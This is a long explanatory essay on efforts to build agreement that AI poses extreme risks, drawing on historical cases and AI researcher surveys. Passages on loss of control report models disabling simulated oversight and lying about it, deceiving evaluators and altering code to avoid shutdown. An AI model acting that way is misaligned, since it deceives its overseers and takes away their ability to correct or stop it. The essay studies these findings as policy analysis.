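# Building agreement among scientists, publics and governments that AI poses extreme risks

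## What agreement on extreme AI risk means, and why it is said to come first

Efforts to build agreement about extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) aim to get scientists, citizens and governments to share a view of the worst harms AI could do, so that they will act together against them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing and all raised the possibility that machines could slip out of human control. World leaders asked for the series that includes this report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty members who, according to the United Nations, serve independently of any government or company. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations'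 *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." His remark reflects a theory that people first agree on the danger and then act on it. Critics doubt this theory, and some also consider the agreement premature, mistaken or manufactured by people with something to gain. Readers need definitions of "agreement" and "extreme risk" before they can judge either dispute.

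### The vocabulary

An extreme risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death, irreversible loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. For example, a terrorist group could follow an AI model's advice to make and spread a pathogen that kills millions. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies took this risk seriously enough to release models with extra safeguards in 2025, because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Much smaller harms, such as a chatbot inventing a court case for a careless lawyer, do not count as extreme.

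Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an operator might switch off a misbehaving program and find that it has already copied itself to servers nobody can trace. Bengio and colleagues use a similar definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They exclude "passive" cases, in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions, without any system resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passive cases. This difference matters for surveys, because one respondent may be thinking of a ministry that can no longer function without its software and another of a rogue program, and both may tick "likely" while agreeing on very little. Loss of control also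 doesn't have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even permanent loss could end in a range of ways, including dystopias in which people survive.

A scientific consensus is agreement on a stated claim by the great majority of relevant experts, for reasons connected to evidence. If a thousand researchers signed a letter because their employer wanted them to, their signatures would not show a consensus. A consensus can also be narrow. The standard example is that humans are warming the climate, and Grundmann (2017) observes in *Climate science consensus and climate policy* that the agreement covers minimal claims of that sort, while climate researchers still disagree about much else.

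Experts can also agree about what they don't know. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the website of the OECD's AI policy observatory, says that consensus on AI "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know". If nine in ten experts agreed that nobody can yet quantify the danger, that would be a consensus a minister could use.

Public agreement means that a stable majority of citizens hold a view, whether or not they rank it as important. If seven in ten people tell pollsters year after year that AI might cause a catastrophe, there is public agreement on that risk. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. The same people may vote based on rents and hospital waiting times without considering AI, so a politician who looks at agreement but not salience may wrongly expect to win votes by acting on AI.

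Coordinated action means restraint or safeguards that several companies or states adopt together because none would adopt them alone. For example, five AI companies might each accept three more months of testing before a release if the other four did the same (game theorists call this an assurance game). Each hesitates to act alone because, according to Bengio and colleagues, competition makes companies trade off investment in safety against speed of release.

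### Four claims that travel together

The sentence "AI poses extreme risks" contains several claims: that extreme harm is possible, that it is likely enough to matter, that it is near, and, very often, that a particular policy is the right response. People can agree on any of these claims and disagree on the others.

Experts disagree even about whether extreme AI risks are possible. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction through loss of control plausible. Others find it implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Counting all these doubters as "unconcerned" hides the difference in their reasons, which affects how they should respond to new evidence. A striking demonstration of new AI abilities should trouble those who expected AI to remain too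 weak, but not those who rely on monitoring.

Judging a risk by its likelihood requires a threshold, and people set thresholds differently. If someone gives a one-in-a-hundred chance to an event that would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives, and she will probably consider that more than enough to justify action. A sceptic may answer that "one in a hundred" was never a measurement. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* gives him some support, acknowledging that AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting and that expert estimates of when AI will reach given levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. The two disagree less about the danger than about whether such a poorly supported number should guide policy, and more agreement about AI would not obviously settle that.

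The same observations can support opposite statements about how near loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks, though models had switched off simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a researcher described loss of control as a gradual erosion of oversight "that's already happening", and pointed to models that deceive evaluators or alter code to avoid shutdown. The laboratory evidence is much the same in both, and the disagreement is over whether a partial and recoverable failure of oversight counts as loss of control. The United Nations panel avoided the term when it described the present in July. Its members wrote that evidence was accumulating of AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with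 little supervision) violating their instructions. Statements about nearness also go out of date quickly, so a count of who agrees with one is of little use without its date.

Two people may accept that catastrophe is possible, likely enough and close, and still disagree about policy, because one wants a halt to the most advanced development and the other thinks a halt would hand the lead to a less careful country. The large assessments deliberately avoid recommending policy. The United Nations panel has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Guterres was under no such restriction, and according to UN News he went from "The science is here" to "do not wait" in the same set of remarks. A government can accept the panel's evidence without following his instruction.

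People can also support a policy without agreeing that AI poses extreme risks. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense may still favour compulsory testing of AI models because she worries about fraud or attacks on hospitals. A policy can therefore have many more supporters than any one reason for it does, which counts against the idea that agreement on the danger has to come first.

### The case for agreeing first

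Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) state that idea most clearly in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative convened in July 2024. They note that managing AI's risks will take coordination among many actors whose interests, values and perceptions differ. Experience with problems such as climate change suggests to them that a shared, science-based picture of reality is "an important first step toward collective action". They therefore think someone should produce such a picture through a process that governments will accept.

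They think this acceptance depends both on good science and on governments seeing the variety of existing perspectives represented. In their view, the process of reaching consensus also has its own political value, because the officials involved form relationships and carry what they learned into other negotiations. The co-chairs of the UN panel have similarly described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that one of them, Yoshua Bengio, founded.

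The claim that agreement comes first could mean that agreement is necessary for joint action, that it makes joint action more likely, or that it is enough to produce it. Pouget and colleagues move between the first two meanings. Their phrase "an important first step" could mean only that agreement helps, but in their introduction they call shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. They then add that it "does not guarantee" cooperation, so they reject the claim that agreement is enough.

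Separating the stronger and weaker versions of the claim is useful because different facts would refute them. One case of governments taking ambitious joint action while the science was still in dispute would show that agreement is not necessary, and one case of governments agreeing firmly and then doing almost nothing would show that it is not sufficient. The moderate claim is compatible with both cases, but it is harder to prove because it requires a comparison across many cases or a believable account of how agreement contributes to action.

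The political scientist Haas (1992) gave such an account in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on what he called epistemic communities, meaning networks of experts with recognised knowledge of a problem. He argued that governments facing a complex technical question often turn to specialists to learn what causes what, and that the answers help them identify their own interests. A trade ministry, for example, cannot tell whether controls on advanced chips would serve its country until somebody explains what the chips make possible. If interests are this unsettled, expert agreement helps decide what each side will bargain for, as well as informing the bargain itself.

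Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He argued that a community of American experts played a key role in creating an international understanding of the problem, relying on theories and abstract models because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. This is encouraging for people who want agreement on AI before a disaster, but the parallel is limited because people had known since 1945 what one bomb did to a city, and there has been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers.

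### Interests, verification and power

A rival school, which includes the sociologist of science Reiner Grundmann, starts from what states and companies want. In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, Grundmann argues that national interests and sovereignty matter as much as knowledge claims about a common good. In *Ozone and climate governance*, he identifies two assumptions that people have carried over from ozone to climate: that science drives policy, and that policymakers need a single international assessment which speaks with "one voice". He finds both problematic in theory and questionable on the evidence.

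Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that a government may be fully convinced that AI could escape human control and still keep developing it, because it expects a rival to do the same and would rather own the dangerous system than face it. Convincing governments of the danger could even speed up the race, since a technology powerful enough to threaten everybody is powerful enough to be worth having first. Verification is a separate obstacle. If neither side can check what the other is training in its data centres, their shared fear gives neither a reason to trust the other's promise, though inspectors and measuring equipment might.

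It also matters how much power the parties to an agreement hold, because AI development is concentrated in a few countries. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. A deal between those two governments could therefore cover nine-tenths of that computing power, whatever the rest of the world believed, while agreement among everyone else would restrain very little.

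On this view, agreement often comes after action. Once a rule exists, inspectors collect data that nobody had before, and companies that have already paid to comply no longer have a motive to sow doubt. The usual example is the ozone layer. Grundmann argues in *Ozone and climate* that governments adopted ambitious rules under scientific uncertainty, and Pielke adds in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that newspapers gave the issue little attention at the time.

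How far the two views conflict depends largely on whose agreement is at issue. Pielke's point counts against the need for an aroused public, but leaves open whether the negotiators themselves had to believe in the danger. Even a bargain based entirely on inspections and threats requires both sides to think there is something worth inspecting. So the rival view mainly weakens the demand that everyone agree on everything. Haas's argument, in turn, works best while governments are unsure what they want. An expert report is much less likely to influence a government that has already decided that leadership in AI is a vital interest.

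### Why AI is a hard case

Nobody has observed the worst outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how the capabilities and propensities of today's systems would scale up to loss of control. The systems being studied also keep changing. One study that the United Nations panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The UN's climate panel typically takes five to seven years to complete an assessment, according to Pouget and colleagues. Even at the slower rate, the task length would double eight times within five years. This creates what the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma, in which proof may come too late to use.

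Most of the experts work for AI companies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that over 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry by 2022, and the United Nations panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. It is unclear which way this would bias the experts. An employee might play down the danger to keep regulators away, or play it up to make the product seem powerful and worth buying. Outsiders would struggle to check for either bias because the companies keep much of the relevant data private.

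## Testing the thesis on earlier dangers

People who debate whether agreement has to come before action usually argue from history, and they tend to pick from the same five cases: the ozone layer, climate change, fallout from nuclear tests, the first DNA-splicing experiments, and mirror organisms, which nobody has built yet. In each case it matters who agreed, on which claim, and whether they did so before or after anybody acted. These cases are a poor sample because people remember the dangers that somebody acted on, so they are more useful for refuting the strong versions of the thesis than for proving the moderate one.

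### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can do this repeatedly. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. This was a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any ozone loss. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), an executive from DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

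Even so, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. But in 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research and sharing information. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that this was two months before British scientists published their discovery of the "ozone hole", a drop of about 40% in springtime ozone over their Antarctic station since the 1960s. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

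Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the arguments for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories" (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

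Much of the proof came in March 1988, in the report of the Ozone Trends Panel. More than 100 scientists had reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data, and they found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986. They wrote that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the loss over Antarctica. They were more careful about the northern losses, which "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other trace gases. They also rejected earlier reports of much larger global losses, because those relied on satellite instruments that had deteriorated in orbit.

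In Benedick's recollection, the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", while Grundmann says its members agreed that ozone had declined but not on the causes. Benedick's account fits Antarctica, and Grundmann's fits the populated north.

The 1988 panel could not have helped pave the way to the negotiations, as Sunstein says it did, because they had ended in 1987. But there is good evidence that it influenced what came next. Early in March 1988, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the panel's findings had come out, the company announced that it would phase them out. In September the head of the EPA cited the panel when he called for going beyond the Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. In 1990 governments agreed in London to eliminate several CFCs.

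Benedick also calls international scientific consensus "essential" to the treaty, although he says the theories were unproven. These statements are consistent if the consensus was about what would happen if CFC use kept growing. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a joint assessment that about 150 scientists from several countries had worked on for more than a year, concluded that such growth would lead to large ozone losses. So by 1987 the negotiators had an agreed mechanism and agreed projections, but no agreed evidence that CFCs had already done any harm.

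### Did the experts do it, or the costs?

Haas's idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts to whom governments turn, is the best-known account of how such agreement could produce a treaty. He writes in his *Introduction* that members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. The shared policy project sets them apart from an ordinary profession such as geology, whose members share standards of evidence but are not all trying to get the same law passed.

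Members advise officials, and some also take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast any one minister. A government they have persuaded may then persuade other governments.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a community of this kind affected the timing and strictness of the CFC rules. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, names members including Molina, Rowland and Robert Watson of NASA, who chaired the Ozone Trends Panel. It also names Benedick and his superior at the State Department. Including officials gives the community access to government, but it makes the theory harder to test. If officials who favoured the treaty count as members, it is almost true by definition that the members influenced policy.

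Sunstein prefers to explain the Montreal Protocol by its costs and benefits to the United States. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion (in 1985 dollars), largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer up to the year 2165. Acting alone, the United States would have paid the same $21 billion and still gained $1,373 billion, so it had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Officials in the Reagan administration were divided over controls until a study by the Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion.

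Industry had its own reasons to support limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the programme in 1986, the year it came out in favour of international limits. American producers, who had already lost the spray-can market at home, also wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. But no company had the substitutes ready. As late as 1988, observers did not expect companies to make HFC-134a, a leading replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators, on a commercial scale before 1993. DuPont seems to have gambled that its own laboratories would develop substitutes, and Falkner gives corporate technology most weight in explaining how the treaty was later tightened, from 1988 to 1995.

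Comparing Britain with the United States supports the view that costs shaped policy on CFCs. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, and British officials could read the same assessments as their American counterparts. Yet the British government resisted strict controls, out of concern for Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. The company accepted controls once it saw a market for substitutes. If shared science alone had driven policy, Britain should have acted at about the same time as the United States.

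However, Sunstein's explanation still depends on the science. The $3,575 billion in benefits is a forecast of harm that would happen only if Molina and Rowland were right, and an official who was sure they were wrong would have put the benefits at zero. But the Americans didn't need much confidence in the theory. With costs of $21 billion, the treaty was worth signing on the EPA's numbers if there was more than about a 0.6% chance that the benefits were real. Critics can reasonably distrust those numbers, and Daniel Magraw, in a reply to Sunstein, questioned cost-benefit analysis as a method. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, a 6% chance would have been enough. A government can act on a theory that many scientists still doubt when acting costs so little compared with the harm it might prevent.

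The analogy to AI fails mainly because companies and governments would have to give up more to restrict AI. Chemical companies could switch from CFCs to other products, but nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI systems that does the same work without the same dangers. The United States gained by cutting CFCs unilaterally, while a government that unilaterally holds back its AI companies may expect a rival to overtake it. Atmospheric scientists could also use known chemistry to calculate the damage from CFCs, but AI researchers cannot make a comparable calculation for loss of control.

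### Climate: agreement without much action

The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and the panel published its first report in 1990. Governments approve its summaries line by line. By 1995, the IPCC had concluded that there was strong evidence of a human effect on the climate, as Oreskes recounts in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues reviewed thousands of research abstracts and found that 97% of those taking a position attributed the warming to people.

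Governments responded, but weakly. In 1992 they signed a framework convention without numerical limits because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target of cutting emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own measures. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, so near-unanimity among scientists is not enough to secure strong action by governments.

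Sunstein again points to costs, since influential American analyses suggested that the United States would lose more from Kyoto than it gained. He also notes that Europe and the United States swapped positions. Europeans who had accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" over ozone came to advocate strict climate rules, while the Americans adopted Europe's earlier position of waiting for more evidence. This reversal is hard to explain by one side having more respect for science than the other.

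Some people still see the IPCC as a model for AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to build consensus as the IPCC does, and notes that IPCC reports have been closely tied to agreements such as Kyoto and Paris. That doesn't show that the agreements would have been weaker without the reports, and Bommasani acknowledges that governments can set important policy without consulting scientists. Grundmann credits the IPCC with putting warming on the political agenda, but in *Ozone and climate* (2006), a comparison of media coverage of ozone depletion and warming, he concluded that success depends on a climate of expectation and on pressure from leading countries.

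Perhaps climate scientists agreed on the wrong claim. A finance minister deciding how much to spend needs an estimate of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The IPCC's fifth assessment estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming, and Grundmann observes that the problem could look minimal or catastrophic depending on the value assumed. AI experts could likewise all sign a statement that catastrophe is possible without helping the minister judge how much prevention is worth.

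A consensus can also become a sign of political allegiance. Pielke (2006), in *On the Value of "Consensus"*, accepts the IPCC's conclusions but complains that the idea of consensus had become a "political touchstone", which people used more to advance agendas than to work out policy. Efforts to build agreement on AI risk could run into the same problem if people start using acceptance of the consensus to tell which side someone is on.

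Climate is a harder problem than AI in one respect. Almost every country and industry emits greenhouse gases, whereas a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, so AI looks more like ozone. But AI is harder in terms of evidence, because climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 and have temperature records going back a century further, while AI researchers have a few years of data on systems that keep changing.

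### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Over the next few years researchers traced strontium-90 from pasture to milk to children. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of the explosions that the body stores in bone. In St Louis they collected thousands of baby teeth, and by 1961 they could show that strontium-90 was rising in the teeth of children born as testing increased.

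Scientists agreed that fallout was getting into people but disagreed about how much harm it did. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. He argued that even very small doses would cause cancers and birth defects when spread over the whole world. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, thought the effects were too small to justify stopping the tests. Neither had won the argument by 1963, but parents who read about radioactive milk became alarmed without waiting for it to be settled.

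The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. Talks on a complete ban stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. That August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests to continue.

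The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Public alarm and the experience of the Cuban missile crisis gave leaders reasons to want a treaty, and its scope depended on what they could verify. Each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's borders, but it was much harder to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The arms race continued. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and France and China refused to sign.

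The nuclear test ban is the closest of the five cases to a deal between rival AI powers, but the differences are discouraging. Other countries could find fallout from nuclear tests in rainwater and children's teeth, whereas training a dangerous AI system releases nothing similar for them to detect. The fallout also came from tests rather than stored weapons, so governments could end the harm that frightened people and still keep their bombs. With AI, the feared harm comes from having and using the systems.

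### Scientists who restrained themselves

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources). They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. They argued that nobody knew whether this would start an epidemic, and that it made sense to wait until people had thought about it. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

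In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with rules that required tighter containment for riskier experiments. Containment included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

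In this case scientists acted almost as soon as they agreed, because they were the ones who would have done the experiments. They agreed only that they did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and this was enough for a pause that delayed their work by some months. People who think warnings about AI are premature can also cite Asilomar, as a case in which experts restrained themselves over a danger that turned out to be small. The decisions made at Asilomar did not restrain the Soviet government, which at about the same time was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons.

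AI researchers would find this harder to repeat. Genentech, which started the commercial use of recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after Asilomar, so no industry had money at stake at the meeting. Many leading AI researchers work for companies that would lose revenue during a pause, and no single public funder can impose conditions on them.

Mirror life is the most recent case. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators, which depend on recognising the usual shapes. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create one, supporting their call with a 299-page technical report. They made the argument more briefly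 in the journal *Science*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying to create mirror bacteria.

The response was quick compared with the other cases. ECOticias lists a conference in Paris in June 2025, another meeting in Manchester, a recommendation from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a global moratorium, and refusals by two American funders to pay for such work. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing". Policy researchers were still proposing binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, while *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026)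 recommended that American policymakers advance legislation and treaties in parallel because these take so long.

Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists behind the warning, told AAI (2025), the news site of the American Association of Immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". People at the 2025 meetings agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but continued to debate what to do about earlier-stage research, some of which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. Similarly, people who would all refuse to build an uncontrollable AI may disagree about whether the next model is a step towards one.

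The case of mirror bacteria is encouraging for supporters of the thesis because experts from several fields agreed on the risk of a catastrophe nobody had seen. But those experts could reason from well-established immunology and ecology, while AI researchers have no equally accepted theory of how a system would escape control. Also, no one makes money from mirror bacteria yet, so no one has been seriously tempted to break the agreement.

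### What is left of the thesis

| Case | Who agreed, and on what | Timing | Where the analogy to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Atmospheric scientists, on how CFCs could destroy ozone | Mechanism before the 1987 treaty, much of the attribution after it | Companies could sell substitutes |
| Climate | Nearly all climate scientists, that people are warming the planet | Before most of the action, which stayed weak | Almost every country and industry emits |
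| Nuclear tests | Scientists, that fallout was reaching people's bodies | Before the 1963 treaty, with the size of the harm still in dispute | Other countries could detect the tests |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, that nobody knew the risk | Almost together, in 1974–75 | A small field, with no industry yet |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, that nobody should build it | Before anyone can build it, with mostly voluntary action so far | Nobody profits from it |

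The climate case clearly shows that agreement is not enough to make governments act. The ozone and test ban cases show that governments can act before experts agree that harm is already happening or how large it will be. In all five cases, though, the people who pushed for action shared a believable account of how the harm could come about, even when that account was only "we can't rule this out". Five cases are too few to show that such an account is always necessary, but none of them offers a precedent for advocating action on AI without one.

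The ozone case after 1987 best supports the moderate claim, that agreement makes joint action more likely. Firmer evidence helped to turn a 50% cut into a phase-out. By then a treaty and a market for substitutes already existed, so governments and companies could act on the scientists' findings. Who agrees also seems to matter more than how many do, since a few hundred biologists could stop their own experiments within months, while thousands of climate scientists could only advise the people who burn coal.

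## Measuring what AI researchers believe

John Cook and his colleagues could measure agreement on climate change by counting papers, because thousands of papers took a position on what was causing the warming. Few AI papers take a position on whether AI will kill millions of people, so finding out what AI researchers believe requires asking them.

The simplest way to find out what AI researchers believe is a mass survey, in which as many researchers as possible answer the same questions once. A Delphi panel is smaller and slower. Its members rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons, and revise their ratings over several rounds. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. The scores measure how well each person forecasts, but if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score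 the forecasts of extinction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of mass surveys. It emails people who have published at leading AI venues, drawing on two venues at first and six from 2023.

| Survey date | Share who replied | Respondents | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 17% | 738 | 5% | 15.7% |
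| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2016 question was about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example. Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The last three rows show answers to that question. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so only some saw this one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 149 people answered this version in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

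For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

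### Does the median researcher say 10%?

In September 2026, "AI researchers say 10%" could have meant either the AI Impacts median or an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his time frame correctly in the article but changed it to "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him and then wrote "by 2030", which shortens his ten years to about four.

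The survey respondents were answering a different question from Hubinger's, with no deadline and with an outcome that people might survive. The median respondent in December 2024 gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at some point. This does not show that the median researcher gives extinction itself a 10% chance, or expects it within ten years. Newspapers had already left out disempowerment when reporting the 2023 survey, with headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

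Opinion changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, 51% did across all three wordings, and the mean answer to the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

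Researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for a catastrophe from "future AI advances" but 10% for one from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second kind can't be more likely, because every catastrophe of that kind is also a catastrophe from AI advances. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

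Forecasts of timing show an even bigger effect. According to Portfolio, respondents in the fourth survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A reader who saw only the first date would think governments had far less time to prepare than a reader who saw only the second.

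Estimates also vary widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Respondents did disagree about how large the risk is, but there was more agreement that it is not negligible. At least three-quarters gave 1% or more, and many people would consider a 1% chance of a catastrophe of this size far too high.

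Researchers who assign a substantial probability to catastrophe may still worry more about other things. In the fourth survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question.

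Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A minister could therefore cite this survey as evidence that researchers support safety funding, but not that they support a slowdown.

### The people who did not reply

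Suppose a pollster invites 2,000 researchers and 300 reply (15%), of whom 135 (45%) give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The true share among all 2,000 could be anywhere from about 7% (135 people), if none of the other 1,700 would give at least 10%, to about 92% (1,835 people), if all of them would. Inviting more people doesn't narrow this range unless a larger proportion of them reply. With the fourth survey's figures (10% replying, 51% of them giving at least 10%), the range is about 5% to 95%.

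These are the limits of what is possible, and neither is plausible, but moderate bias would matter too. If the researchers who didn't respond were half as likely as those who did to give at least 10%, the true share in the example would be 26% instead of 45%.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts gives reasons to think the bias in its 2023 survey was small. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and respondents were paid, so even people with no interest in catastrophe had a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

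AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, which is good evidence against the most obvious bias, that people already worried about AI produced the result. It cannot rule out other biases. Researchers who consider such forecasts meaningless might ignore the invitation however little they have thought about AI risk, and AI Impacts knows of a few who declined because of their opinions.

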